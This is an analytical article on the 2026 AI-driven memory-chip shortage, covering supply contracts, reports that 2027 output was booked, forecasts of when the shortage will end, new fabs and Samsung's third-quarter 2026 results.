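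But the contracts also make it safer to add capacity. Samsung and Micron both said that knowing more about future demand would help them invest. If customers have overestimated their needs, all three producers could build capacity for memory that nobody will want in 2029. Deposits discourage customers from ordering the same memory twice, but don't correct an honest mistake about how fast AI will grow. Producers outside these contracts, such as CXMT, can also expand as they like.

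The contracts may even make prices less stable for everyone else. Suppose customers normally buy 100 units from a producer, 65 of them under contract, and then everyone's needs fall by 20%. Contract customers need only 52 units but still have to take 65, so they have 13 to spare. The other customers need 28 instead of 35. If they buy the spare 13 units from the contract customers, they need only 15 from the producer:

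| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Producer's sales under contract | 65 | 65 |
| Producer's other sales | 35 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

A 20% fall in demand has become a 57% fall in the producer's sales outside the contracts, where prices can drop. If the contract customers keep the spare memory instead of reselling it, they will need less later, which only delays the fall. Either way, the producer's contract income holds up, but there is still too much memory. The reverse happens in a shortage, when customers without contracts compete for the small amount left over.

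The contracts signed in 2026 also have similar end dates. Micron's main agreements end in December 2030, and five-year contracts at Samsung and SK hynix will end around then unless customers extend them. If memory is plentiful by then, many of the largest buyers will be free to demand lower prices at the same time. Yearly extensions would spread out the end dates, but customers have the most reason to agree to them while memory is scarce. Many were asking for extensions in October 2026.

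For these reasons the contracts are more likely to soften the next downturn for the producers than to prevent it. Hsiao (2026) is also cautious, writing in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* that the old pattern of boom and bust is giving way to a contracted business "for now". Morningstar still expected the cycle to turn in 2029. If it does, most of these contracts will have a year or two left, and customers will have to decide whether to keep paying the floor price.

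## The August reports that 2027 output was already booked

Long contracts cover only part of a producer's output. On 4 August 2026, five days after Samsung's call, the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES reported in *2027全年記憶體產能提前售罄 買家「祕而不宣」只怕買不夠* (2026) that the rest of the memory for 2027 had also been sold. It cited unnamed people in the industry, who said that producers had finished negotiating how to divide up their 2027 output, and that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had sold out of DRAM and HBM. They expected NAND, which was less scarce, to be fully booked by the end of August.

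鲍 wrote in *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄* that, according to the report, Samsung, Micron and the American flash maker SanDisk had already sold their NAND for all of 2027, while SK hynix and Japan's Kioxia expected to finish allocating theirs by the end of the month.

Other outlets then repeated the claim without adding evidence. GamingBolt's *RAM, SSDs to Face “Significantly Reduced” Supply Throughout 2027*, published on 6 August, took it from TweakTown, which had taken it from DIGITIMES. GamingBolt labelled the story a rumor but added that none of the three companies planned any extra supply in 2027. That is misleading, because a producer can promise all its output to customers and still make more than the year before. Samsung had just told analysts to expect higher shipments, and Micron planned to ship more each year.

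### All of it, or much of it?

The newspaper's English edition ran the story on the same day with a more cautious summary. Its headline, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026), matches the Chinese version, but according to the summary, manufacturers had completed only "much of" their negotiations for 2027.

Both versions could be right. The Chinese claim of a complete sell-out covers DRAM and HBM at three companies, while the English summary covers memory manufacturers in general, at least two of which were still allocating NAND. The English edition may instead have trusted the sources less.

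Micron's later figures support the cautious version. On 30 September its chief executive said buyers had committed to more than 75% of its planned 2027 production, according to EconoTimes' *KB Securities Estimates Samsung Has Booked 80% of 2027 Memory Output* (2026). In 鲍's account, Micron had sold all of its DRAM, HBM and NAND for 2027 eight weeks earlier. Micron may have counted only firm commitments and left out looser promises, but "more than 75%" would be a surprisingly low figure to give if it had nothing left to sell.

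Chen Li-bai supported the stronger claim. He chairs Adata, a Taiwanese company that buys memory chips and builds them into modules and SSDs. Chen said the three producers had sold out their 2027 capacity long before, and that HBM and AI servers would take about 70% of DRAM capacity. As a customer, he knows what the producers are offering Adata, but he can't see their full order books. Module makers also hold stocks of chips, which become more valuable when people expect a shortage. He may also have heard the news from the same people as the newspaper, in which case his agreement adds little evidence.

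### What an allocation gave the buyer

Many buyers whose supply was "booked" had an allocation, which is an amount of future output that a producer assigns to a buyer, rather than a signed order at an agreed price. According to 鲍, each producer divided its output internally and then told its customers how much they would get. Some of these customers had long-term contracts. Others were small and medium-sized buyers who had received memory in 2026, but whom the producer did not necessarily want to supply under a long contract. Many cloud companies and large brands also paid deposits to secure their share.

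The final price was to be set closer to delivery. A laptop maker might know in August 2026 that it would get enough memory for a million machines in autumn 2027, but not whether that memory would cost $100 or $200 per machine. This makes it hard to plan retail prices or decide how many laptops to build. If the price turned out too high, a buyer without a binding contract might take fewer chips than its allocation, and the producer could sell the rest to someone else.

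Settling the quantities first also affects prices, because buyers who know they will get chips have less reason to outbid each other. People in the industry expected prices to rise less steeply in 2027 than in 2026, though from a very high level. Buyers without an allocation had to compete for whatever became available later.

Some companies did not know that producers were making these decisions in July and August. One person in the industry said that buyers who knew kept quiet because they feared that more competitors would leave them with a smaller share. This secrecy makes the report hard to check. A source at a buyer had little to gain from publicity, but one at a producer or module maker could benefit if worried customers rushed to order.

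### Two different figures of 60% to 70%

According to industry estimates in 鲍's article, producers could usually offer buyers only 60% to 70% of the amount they had originally wanted. Samsung had used the same range a few days earlier for the share of its capacity that it planned to put under long-term contracts. The two figures measure different things:

- the share of a buyer's request that the producer can meet
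- the share of the producer's capacity that is under long-term contract

If customers ask a producer for 150 units and it can make 100, it can meet 67% of their requests. That figure stays the same whether it sells 30 or 90 of the 100 units under long-term contracts.

The share of requests met, like Samsung's fulfillment rate in April, overstates the shortage if customers ask for more than they need. If every customer in this example had added 20% as a precaution, they would need only 125 units in total, and the producer could meet 80% of that need. In November, Hüber wrote in *RAM-Krise* that producers could meet only 60% to 70% of demand. This may be the same estimate, with buyers' requests described as "demand".

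HBM was even scarcer. SK hynix said in October that customers had asked for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, according to The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026).

### What the three companies said

Samsung's statements in July were narrower than the newspaper's claim. Nearly every customer wanted a long-term contract, and Samsung did not have enough capacity for all of them, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "글로벌 5대 고객과 LTA…메모리 60~70% 장기계약*. That doesn't show that its 2027 output was sold out, but it doesn't contradict the report either, since Samsung could have allocated the 30% to 40% of its capacity outside long-term contracts to other customers for 2027 alone.

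Samsung later confirmed the claim for HBM. On 29 October it announced that it had sold all of its 2027 HBM supply at its target prices, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. Customers were still asking for more. This HBM was booked in the ordinary sense, with both quantity and price agreed. But the announcement doesn't show that Samsung had completed these deals by 4 August.

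The Korea Daily described SK hynix's DRAM and HBM as practically sold out through 2029, but this included contracts that were still under negotiation.

### KB Securities' estimate of 80%

On 20 October the Korean brokerage KB Securities estimated that Samsung had secured buyers for about 80% of its planned 2027 memory production through long-term agreements (Moon, 2026, *Samsung's 2027 memory output already 80% booked*). Kim Dong-won, the brokerage's head of research, estimated that the agreements covered all of Samsung's HBM and 70% of its conventional DRAM and NAND.

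These percentages imply how large a share of output HBM must be. If that share is *h*, then:

*h* + 0.7 × (1 − *h*) = 0.8

This gives *h* = 1/3, so HBM must make up a third of Samsung's planned output on whatever measure KB used. The result is sensitive to rounding. If the true total is between 78% and 82%, and the true share for conventional DRAM and NAND is between 68% and 72%, HBM could make up from about 21% to 44% of output.

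KB cannot have been counting bits, because HBM could only be a tiny share of Samsung's bits once NAND is included. A single 256-terabyte SSD, which Samsung planned to launch in early 2027, holds as much data as about 7,000 HBM4 stacks of 36 gigabytes each.

Revenue is more plausible, but Samsung's HBM sales would have to grow about fourteenfold. Its memory revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 140.7 trillion won, and a third of that is about 47 trillion. It sold only 3.3 trillion won of HBM in the first quarter. KB expected Samsung's average HBM price to rise by 100% to 150% in 2027. Even if the price rose to 2.5 times its first-quarter level, Samsung would need to ship nearly six times as much HBM as in that quarter.

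Wafer capacity may fit better, because HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as conventional DRAM. A third would still be high, since the total includes NAND wafers. If 60% of Samsung's memory wafers were for DRAM, more than half of those would have to be for HBM. (The 60% is an assumption.)

The 70% figure for conventional DRAM and NAND is also somewhat uncertain. It is the upper end of Samsung's target for 2030, and at the end of October the company said it was getting close to it, according to The Korea Daily. KB may have assumed that Samsung would reach it in 2027. If the true figure were 60% and HBM were a fifth of output, the total would be 68% instead of 80%.

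Kim also said that large cloud companies were still competing for the remaining 20%. Samsung had therefore probably either not allocated everything by early August or could still change the allocations of customers without contracts. Either way, some of its 2027 output was less firmly booked than the August headlines suggested.

### "Booked through 2029"

On 21 November, the South Korean publication Economy Tribune reported that Samsung had contracts for most of its memory capacity from 2027 through 2029, according to *Samsung's Memory Is Almost Fully Booked Through 2029* (Faisal, 2026). Economy Tribune's industry sources also said that some customers wanted agreements lasting into 2031. The headline of *Samsung's memory chip production capacity through 2029 is already booked* (Shaik, 2026) omits the word "most", but the summary includes it.

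Much of this followed from what Samsung had already announced. A five-year contract signed in 2026 covers 2027, 2028 and 2029. If such contracts took up 60% to 70% of capacity, "most" would be accurate for all three years.

In the talks about 2031, customers may also have wanted only one more year of supply, rather than the five that Faisal describes. 박 (2026) explains in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* that under Samsung's yearly extensions, a contract that runs to 2030 would run to 2031 after the first extension.

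A target can also end up reported as a current figure as people repeat it. In September, *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity* (Han, 2026) cited supply chain sources who put the share of capacity under long-term agreements at about 70% for Samsung and SK hynix, 60% for Micron and 50% for Kioxia. Kioxia's figure matches its target for 2028, which 박 had reported in August, and Samsung's matches the top of its target range for 2030. Six weeks later, SK hynix put its own share at only "more than half".

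### How the figures fit together

In early December the market research firm IDC gave a much lower figure. It estimated that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took up about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

| Published in 2026 | Producers | What the figure counts | Share |
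|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August (DIGITIMES) | Samsung, SK hynix, Micron | 2027 DRAM and HBM allocated to buyers | All |
| 17 September (Han) | Samsung and SK hynix | Capacity for long-term agreements | About 70% |
| 30 September (EconoTimes) | Micron | Planned 2027 output with commitments from buyers | Over 75% |
| 20 October (Moon) | Samsung | Planned 2027 output under long-term agreements, including HBM | About 80% |
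| 1 November (The Korea Daily) | SK hynix | 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements | Over half |
| 21 November (Faisal) | Samsung | 2027–2029 capacity under contract | Most |
| 3 December (Android Authority) | Whole market | Capacity taken by supply agreements and locked-in AI orders | About half |

Most of these figures can be true at once because they count different things. Say a hypothetical producer plans to make 100 units of memory in 2027. It has sold 20 units of HBM at agreed prices and 45 units of other memory under five-year contracts. It has promised another 30 to smaller customers at prices to be decided later, and has not yet assigned the last 5.

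| What counts as booked | Share of output |
|---|---|
| Quantity and price both agreed | 20% |
| Five-year contracts, excluding HBM | 45% |
| HBM and five-year contracts | 65% |
| Everything assigned to a buyer | 95% |

A journalist could accurately report any of these figures, and a headline writer could describe the last one as "sold out".

IDC's figure also covers the whole market, including smaller producers that may have few long-term contracts. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If 80% of Samsung's output, 50% of SK hynix's and 75% of Micron's were committed, and nothing from anyone else, the total would be about 60% of the market. With 65% for Samsung, it would be about 54%. (This weights the companies by their third-quarter DRAM revenue, although some of the figures include NAND, so it is only approximate.)

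Much of the remaining half may already have been allocated to phone and PC makers, who would not appear in a count of supply agreements and AI orders. Shops could still have memory to sell in 2027 even if output is sold out, because the buyers include PC makers and module makers such as Adata, which sell it on to consumers.

### What was left for phones and PCs

Producers served cloud and AI companies first, so phone and PC makers expected to receive noticeably less DRAM in 2027 than in 2026, according to 鲍. This can happen even while total output grows. If DRAM output rises by 20% and the share going to HBM and AI servers rises from 60% to 70%, the amount left for everyone else falls from 40 units to 36, or by 10%. (The 70% is Chen's estimate for 2027, but the other numbers are invented.)

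IDC's forecasts, reported on 3 December, suggest that the shortage was already having a large effect. IDC expected shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14% in 2026 and to fall again in 2027. It also expected the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026. These figures imply that total spending on phones would still rise by about 11% that year (0.86 × 1.29 ≈ 1.11).

Shipments of the cheapest phones were falling fastest. IDC expected shipments of phones priced below $200 to fall by two-thirds, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Some of these phones will still be sold, but for $200 or more. For example, a phone that sold for $160 in 2025 would cost about $206 after a 29% increase.

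Total sales also support this. Companies shipped roughly 1.25 billion phones in 2025. If shipments fell by 14% in both 2026 and 2027, they would be about 325 million lower in 2027, which is less than the 353 million drop in phones under $200. So unless shipments fall by more than 14% in 2027, some buyers must be moving to more expensive phones or paying more for similar ones.

The average price can also rise without any phone becoming more expensive. If a company sells four phones at $150 and six at $500, the average is $360. If it sells two fewer of the cheap ones, the average rises to about $413, an increase of 15%. IDC's 29% probably combines this effect with real price increases, so a particular phone's price may have risen by more or less than that.

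A phone maker with a limited allocation of memory has good reason to drop its cheapest models first. Suppose a cheap phone has 4 gigabytes of DRAM and earns $8, while an expensive one has 12 gigabytes and earns $180. The cheap phone earns $2 per gigabyte and the expensive one $15. As long as people will buy more of the expensive phones, the company earns more by putting its memory in them. PC makers can make the same choice between cheap and expensive laptops.

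A company can also keep making a cheap model but put less memory in it. If it had 10% less DRAM, it could build the same number of phones with 10% less memory in each. Shipment figures alone would then understate what buyers had lost.

IDC's forecasts for 2026 are fairly safe because most of the year's sales had happened by December. Its 2027 forecasts are less certain, partly because many phone and PC makers still did not know what their allocated memory would cost.

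## Other forecasts of when the shortage would end

Forecasts from the summer of 2026 put the end of the shortage anywhere from 2028 to the mid-2030s. Some of them disagree less than they seem to, because forecasters used "end" to mean different events.

### When is a shortage over?

A shortage ends when buyers can get all the memory they want at the current price, even if that price is very high. When high prices lead a phone maker to drop a model, more memory is left for other buyers, which helps end the shortage.

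Prices may start to fall before or after the end of the shortage. Spot prices can drop as soon as traders expect more supply. Contract prices can stay high for a while after the shortage ends if customers are still rebuilding their stocks.

A return to 2025 prices would take much longer. TrendForce's estimates put contract prices for conventional DRAM at 4.4 to 4.8 times their mid-2025 level, so they would have to fall by 77% to 79% to return to it. At 10% a quarter, that would take about three and a half years. Retail prices had risen by a similar amount. Notebookcheck found 32 gigabytes of DDR5 selling for $394, up from $91 the previous August. If that price fell by a third, many people would call the crisis over, but the memory would still cost nearly three times as much as it did that August.

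The long-term contracts make a full return to 2025 prices even less likely before 2031. Micron's price floors are probably 40% to 60% of its spring 2026 prices, which would be roughly two to three times the 2025 level. Prices in mid-2025 were also unusually low. Samsung's chip division had a margin of only 1% in spring 2025, so a return to those prices would be a sign of a glut.

### Was 2028 too optimistic?

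In early August, Giannotti's *Samsung pinta cenário pessimista e aponta para falta de chips até 2028* (2026) called Samsung's forecast pessimistic, but noted that others expected the shortage to last past 2030. Five days later, Thairath Online's *Samsung Warns RAM Crisis Will Worsen in 2027 and Extend Through 2028* (2026) suggested that the forecast might be "overly optimistic".

The Thai article based this on a report by the consulting firm Deloitte, as described in GamesBeat's *RAMageddon*. Deloitte expected the three big producers to raise their combined capital spending by nearly 340% between 2024 and 2027, but did not expect the new supply before 2029 or 2030. Samsung had said much the same about new fabs, so the two seem to disagree only if 2028 is read as the year Samsung expected the shortage to end.

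Deloitte's date is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the firm took it from an article in the magazine Business Today. Deloitte itself concluded more cautiously that tight supply and high prices might last until 2029 or even 2030 if the largest cloud companies kept buying.

### SK hynix's case for 2030

SK hynix expected a longer shortage than Samsung did. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said on 10 July that 2027 would bring the worst shortage in the industry's history and that demand would exceed supply even after 2030, 권 reported. He was slightly less pessimistic in late August, when he said at a ceremony in Indiana that the company expected the shortage to last through the end of 2030, according to The Korea Times' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). He saw no clear signs of a downturn and thought that when one came, demand would grow more slowly instead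 of collapsing. But he said nobody knew exactly how long the shortage would last, according to Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end* (2026). The company repeated the 2030 forecast in October, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026).

Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, which includes SK hynix, told reporters in July that customers had asked the chipmaker for 60% to 100% more AI memory in 2027 than in 2026. Since AI already accounted for more than half of memory consumption, he expected total demand to grow by at least 50% to 60% (Moon, 2026, *South Korea's SK chief warns AI memory shortage could turn geopolitical*).

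This "at least" is hard to justify. If demand from everyone else stays flat, total growth is the AI share multiplied by the growth in AI demand:

| AI share of demand | AI demand grows 60% | AI demand grows 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 60% | 36% | 60% |

Chey's minimum therefore matches the highest requests. Under the lowest requests, with AI making up half of demand, all other demand would have to grow by 40% for total demand to grow by 50%, at a time when phone and PC makers were cutting back. The requests may also count some servers more than once.

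Chey also said that supply would hardly grow in 2027, according to 조's *최태원 "내년 메모리 수요 50% 이상 증가… 美에도 팹 지어야* (2026). TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* (2026), published the same month, forecast that DRAM supply would grow by 24% in bits. Both can be roughly right if Chey meant factory capacity. The chip equipment association SEMI expected world memory capacity to rise from 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 to 4.2 million in 2027, or about 2%. Most of the additional bits would then come from newer processes. However, SEMI's figures include NAND, and DRAM capacity may grow faster.

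Jukan Choi, an analyst who had expected the shortage to end in 2028, began to doubt that date in February when he saw SEMI data showing DRAM capacity growing just 4.8% a year through 2030, according to Tom's Guide. That figure measures wafer capacity, so it leaves out increases in the number of bits each wafer holds. If that number also grows 15% a year, 4.8% more wafers means about 21% more memory each year.

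Even so, Chey was probably right that the gap between supply and demand would widen. The lowest figure for demand growth in the table is 30%, which is higher than TrendForce's 24% for supply growth.

Both men had reasons to talk about scarcity. Kwak gave his July interview on the day SK hynix listed on the Nasdaq, raising about $26.5 billion. A week later Chey said demand for memory would probably lift the company's shares over the long term, according to The Korea Times' *SK chief says SK hynix shares likely to trend upward* (2026). He was also pressing the government to provide water and power for new fabs, and a severe shortage strengthens that request.

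But Chey also called current prices "abnormal" and said they had to come down, because otherwise the market would shrink and many competitors would enter it. In August he said that AI had made the memory cycle much longer but had not ended it, 凤凰网 reported.

In December 2025, Micron expected memory supply to stay tight beyond 2026. It also predicted that the HBM market would reach $100 billion a year in 2028, about the size of the whole DRAM market in 2024, according to PC Gamer.

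### Companies with memory in the warehouse

Chen Li-bai of Adata made the longest forecast, saying in July that the DRAM shortage would last another ten years. He expected robots, driverless vehicles and satellites to need memory too, and thought the three biggest memory makers had learned from past gluts to expand cautiously. Tom's Hardware's *Adata chairman says DRAM shortage will last another 10 years* points out that Adata had more than NT$30 billion of chips in stock by late February. A 20% rise in the price of those chips would add NT$6 billion to the stock's value.

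The chief executive of Phison, which makes controller chips for SSDs, cited estimates from chip factories that the shortage would last until 2030 or even for a decade, according to Wccftech. Other companies with similar interests gave earlier dates. Peter Shu, chairman of the module maker Transcend, thought memory might stay short into 2028, according to Borecraft's *Transcend chair says memory shortage runs into 2028*. In November the head of Team Group, another module maker, expected supply and demand to balance no earlier than late 2028, according to Herbst's (2026) *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*. So owning a lot of memory doesn't by itself explain Chen's forecast, though he offered little evidence for the years after 2030.

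### Who expected relief sooner

Morningstar expected the memory cycle to turn down in 2029, after sharp increases in capacity in 2027 and 2028. Until then it expected DRAM prices to stay strong, partly because of the long-term contracts. It kept the 2029 date after Samsung's full results. This is compatible with Samsung's own forecast, since supply could stay short through 2028 and prices could start to fall in 2029. Morningstar's analysts owned no shares in the companies they wrote about.

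MS Hwang of Counterpoint called 2028 the likely turning point because a new group of fabs would be increasing production by then (Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*). The bank UBS expected DRAM to stay short until at least the second quarter of 2028, 권 reported. According to *AI's Memory Shortage Runs Into 2028* (2026), Goldman Sachs thought the market would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 and stay tight into 2028, and it used this forecast to recommend memory shares. IDC (2026) said only that the imbalance would last beyond 2027 in important parts of the market.

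The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell disagreed with Samsung most directly. In September it forecast that the gap between supply and demand would narrow significantly in 2027 as DRAM capacity expanded and demand shifted (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). It still expected the market to grow through 2028 and possibly decline in 2029.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | What it expected |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | March | Turning point in 2028 |
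| Goldman Sachs | May | Tight into 2028 |
| UBS | By July | DRAM short until at least April–June 2028 |
| Morningstar | July | Cycle turns in 2029 |
| Chen, Adata | July | DRAM short for another ten years |
| Samsung | July | Short through 2028, no forecast after that |
| Deloitte | Summer | Tight until 2029 or 2030 if cloud demand holds |
| Kwak, SK hynix | August | Short through the end of 2030 |
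| Sigmaintell | September | Gap narrows in 2027, possible decline in 2029 |

NAND could recover before DRAM because it has more producers, which gives buyers more room to bargain. Laptop buyers could then see the price of storage fall while the price of working memory keeps rising. DIGITIMES reported on 4 August that some observers expected new capacity and weak consumer demand to loosen the NAND market in the second half of 2027. People in the industry told the newspaper that they doubted this and expected data centers to keep buying SSDs and supply to stay tight into 2028.

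### Fear of another bust

Investors had begun to worry about a glut before Samsung gave its forecast. Micron's shares fell 15.5% in the first two days of July and SanDisk's fell 23.3%, according to Axios' *Why the memory chip boom is a problem* (2026), although SanDisk was still up about 3,700% over twelve months. Later that month, Wang's *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (2026) reported that investors were asking whether record spending on AI data centers could lead to too much DRAM. Samsung dismissed the idea on its July call, arguing that new capacity takes too long to build, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to break ground on 2nd fab in Taylor* (2026).

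That argument leaves out the possibility that AI companies will buy less. Meta and other cloud companies were renting out spare computing capacity, which some investors took as a sign that they had built too much. Chen disagreed, saying that analysts should not judge long-term demand from one company's utilization. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, who has followed the chip industry since the 1980s, thought the boom looked like earlier ones, only bigger, and told Fortune (2026) that it too would pass.

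### Chinese producers

Investors were also worried about China. CXMT's shares had made a strong stock market debut, and a state-owned Chinese company had reportedly begun mass-producing immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers, according to the Associated Press (Kim). US-led export controls limit which of these machines Chinese chipmakers can buy abroad, so a domestic supplier could help them expand.

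Tom's Hardware reported that CXMT was approaching Micron's scale in DRAM output in 2026, but CXMT had only about 9% of market revenue, compared with Micron's 20.6%. If both companies process a similar number of wafers, CXMT earns less than half as much from each. CXMT sells little or no HBM, and its older processes put fewer bits on each wafer, so it supplies less memory than its wafer count suggests.

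The Chinese companies' published plans mostly give sums of money, from which the resulting number of wafers can't be calculated. In its December 2025 prospectus, CXMT planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion), of which 20.5 billion was for upgrading its production lines and DRAM technology and 9 billion for research. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main NAND maker, set up a company with a registered capital of 20.7 billion yuan (about $2.9 billion) in September 2025 for the third phase of its Wuhan site. Both companies can spend more than these sums, since they also have profits and state support. By comparison, Samsung's chip division spent 15.4 trillion won (about $10.7 billion) in the second quarter of 2026 alone, though some of that went to its foundry business.

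A small producer can still affect world supply if it grows quickly. For example, a company that makes 10% of the world's DRAM and expands output by 50% in a year adds 5 percentage points to world supply growth. (These are round numbers, not a forecast for CXMT.) In October, TechRadar's *Chinese chipmaker could hugely ramp up RAM production in 2028* reported that analysts expected Chinese output to surge through 2028 but thought ordinary consumers were unlikely to benefit much. Taiwan's Nanya was also expanding and planned to quadruple its capital spending to $6.2 billion in 2027.

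### The new fabs

Samsung's main addition is P5, its fifth plant in Pyeongtaek, which it wants to start up in 2028, according to Tsai's *Samsung speeds Pyeongtaek P5 fab toward 2028 output*. Hornbeck's *Samsung speeds up construction of P5 cleanroom for HBM production* (2026) reported that the company had moved preparatory cleanroom work forward from early 2027 to the last quarter of 2026. P5 will have three cleanroom floors, compared with two in Samsung's earlier Pyeongtaek plants, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Differentiation from Existing Plants with the Introduction of the "Triple Fab"*.

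Samsung also planned to break ground on a second, identical P5 line in July 2026 instead of early 2027, according to Borecraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*. Copying the first line should save time, because customers would not have to approve the chips again. With the usual construction time, the second line would produce its first wafers between mid-2029 and early 2030.

Moon reported that SK hynix had brought forward the opening of the first cleanroom at its new Yongin site from May to February 2027, and was turning its M15X plant in Cheongju into a base for HBM. The Micron dates in the table come from company announcements in December 2025 and January 2026 and may have changed since.

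| Owner and site | First output | Planned size |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix, Cheongju M15X | 2026 | More than 20 trillion won |
| SK hynix, Yongin, first fab | Cleanroom opens February 2027, more DRAM from 2028 | 21.6 trillion won added to the budget in March 2026 |
| Micron, Boise, Idaho, first fab | Mid-2027 | 600,000 square feet of cleanroom |
| Micron, Tongluo, Taiwan (bought from another chipmaker) | Second half of 2027 | 300,000 square feet of cleanroom |
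| Samsung, Pyeongtaek P5, first line | 2028 | More than 60 trillion won (industry estimate) |
| Micron, Singapore (NAND) | Second half of 2028 | 700,000 square feet of cleanroom |
| Micron, Boise, Idaho, second fab | End of 2028 | Not given |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek P5, second line | 2029 or 2030 (estimate from construction time) | More than 160 trillion won for both lines (press report) |
| Micron, Clay, New York | 2030 | Up to four fabs, about $100 billion |

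The table omits SK hynix's Indiana plant because the plant will package HBM using DRAM wafers made elsewhere. In August the company's board approved 35.2 trillion won for a second phase of fab construction in South Korea, part of investments that run through 2031.

Several of these fabs open in 2027, which seems to contradict Chey's statement that "no company has meaningful new capacity coming online next year". But a fab produces very little at first. Suppose a new fab starts in July 2027 and adds 5,000 wafers a month to its output every month until it reaches 100,000:

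| Year | Average wafers a month | Compared with world memory capacity in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8,750 | 0.2% |
| 2028 | 62,500 | 1.5% |
| 2029 | 99,600 | 2.4% |

The fab in this example is invented, and real ones may expand faster or more slowly. Customers also have to test the chips before they buy them in quantity. Fabs that open in 2027 therefore help mostly in 2028, and those that open in 2028 help mostly in 2029. This supports Samsung's forecast for 2027 and most of 2028, as well as Morningstar's expectation of a turn in 2029, when six or seven new fabs could be increasing production at once. Sigmaintell's forecast for 2027 is harder to reconcile with these dates, unless upgrades to existing fabs add a lot of output or demand weakens.

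Much of the later expansion could be delayed. TechInsights' *AI Memory Investment, Apple Price Increases, IBM 0.7nm and Physical AI* (2026) points out that Samsung and SK hynix are building at the same time and competing for construction workers, equipment, electricity and water. South Korea wants to finish the Yongin site in 2033 instead of 2045, but Chey said in July that it still lacked enough water and power. In *Memory Makers Rush to Build New Facilities*, Zuhair expects most of the new fabs' output to go to AI companies, in which case the fabs may do little for PC and phone buyers.

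### How a few points of growth move the date

Small differences in growth rates have a large effect on when supply catches up. TechSpot's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that producers would have to raise output by about 12% a year for two years to close the gap, but that Counterpoint expected only 7.5%. At that rate, output after two years would be about 8% lower than needed.

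The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that in 2026 customers want 120 units of memory and producers make 100. Supply then grows by 24% every year, the rate TrendForce forecast for DRAM in 2027. The end of the shortage depends on how fast demand grows:

| Demand growth per year | Shortage in 2027 | First year without a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10 units | 2028 |
| 16% | 15 units | 2029 |
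| 18% | 18 units | 2030 |
| 20% | 20 units | 2032 |
| 22% | 22 units | 2038 |

If supply grows by 24%, an increase in demand growth from 16% to 20% delays the end of the shortage by three years, to 2032. The delay is the same if demand grows by 16% but supply grows by only 20%. Nobody can forecast either rate to within four percentage points several years ahead, so a forecast that names a single year is more precise than the evidence allows.

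The example can also produce SK hynix's date. If demand jumps by 50% in 2027, as Chey expected, and then grows by 12% a year, supply catches up in 2031. If demand grows by 12% in 2027 as well, supply catches up in 2028. The three-year difference depends entirely on whether customers need as much memory in 2027 as they asked for.

Real markets correct themselves faster than in this example, because high prices reduce demand and encourage producers to build. But the example also leaves out unmet demand that carries over from one year to the next.

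It also shows that a modest slowdown in demand could end the shortage early. Suppose AI makes up 60% of demand in 2026. If AI demand grows by only 10% in 2027 and all other demand falls by 10%, total demand rises from 120 units to about 122, while supply reaches 124. The shortage would end in 2027 even though AI companies bought more memory than in 2026.

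## How the forecast fared from September to December 2026

AI companies were still buying all the memory they could get when Samsung published its third-quarter results on 29 October 2026. Revenue was 195.3 trillion won, up 14% from the second quarter, and operating profit was 107.4 trillion won, up 20% (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*). Both were records for the fourth quarter in a row. The table gives operating profit in trillions of won.

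| Business | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 89.2 | 106.5 |
| Phones and networks | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Televisions and appliances | slight loss | −0.2 |
| Displays | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Harman | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Whole group | 89.5 | 107.4 |

The chip division's revenue rose 15% to 147.1 trillion won and its profit rose 19%, so its margin rose from 70% to about 72%. Memory brought in 140.7 trillion won of that revenue. Before the results, analysts had estimated memory profit at around 110 trillion won (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics 1st Korean firm to top $80 bil*). If that estimate was right, Samsung's other chip businesses lost about 3.5 trillion won.

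Staff bonuses make the third quarter look better compared with the second, because Samsung recorded six months of bonuses at once in the second quarter. They came to about 15 trillion won that quarter and about 11 trillion in the third. A fall in research spending, from 16 trillion won to 14.4 trillion, also distorts the comparison, probably for the same reason.

The exchange rate had a larger effect in the other direction. The dollar and other currencies weakened against the won, which cost Samsung about 10 trillion won compared with the second quarter, according to a Chinese transcript of the October call. Without that loss, operating profit would have risen by 31% instead of 20%. In dollars, profit also rose by about 30%, from the $62 billion that the Associated Press calculated for the second quarter to the figure in its Fortune story, *Samsung reports record $80.5 billion quarterly profit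 as AI chip demand surges* (2026).

### July's guidance and the outcome

In July Samsung had given analysts targets for the third quarter. It met the one for HBM4 but shipped less NAND than planned.

| | Guidance in July | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4 sales | More than triple | More than tripled |
| DRAM bits shipped | Up by a mid-single-digit percentage | Up by a low to mid-single-digit percentage |
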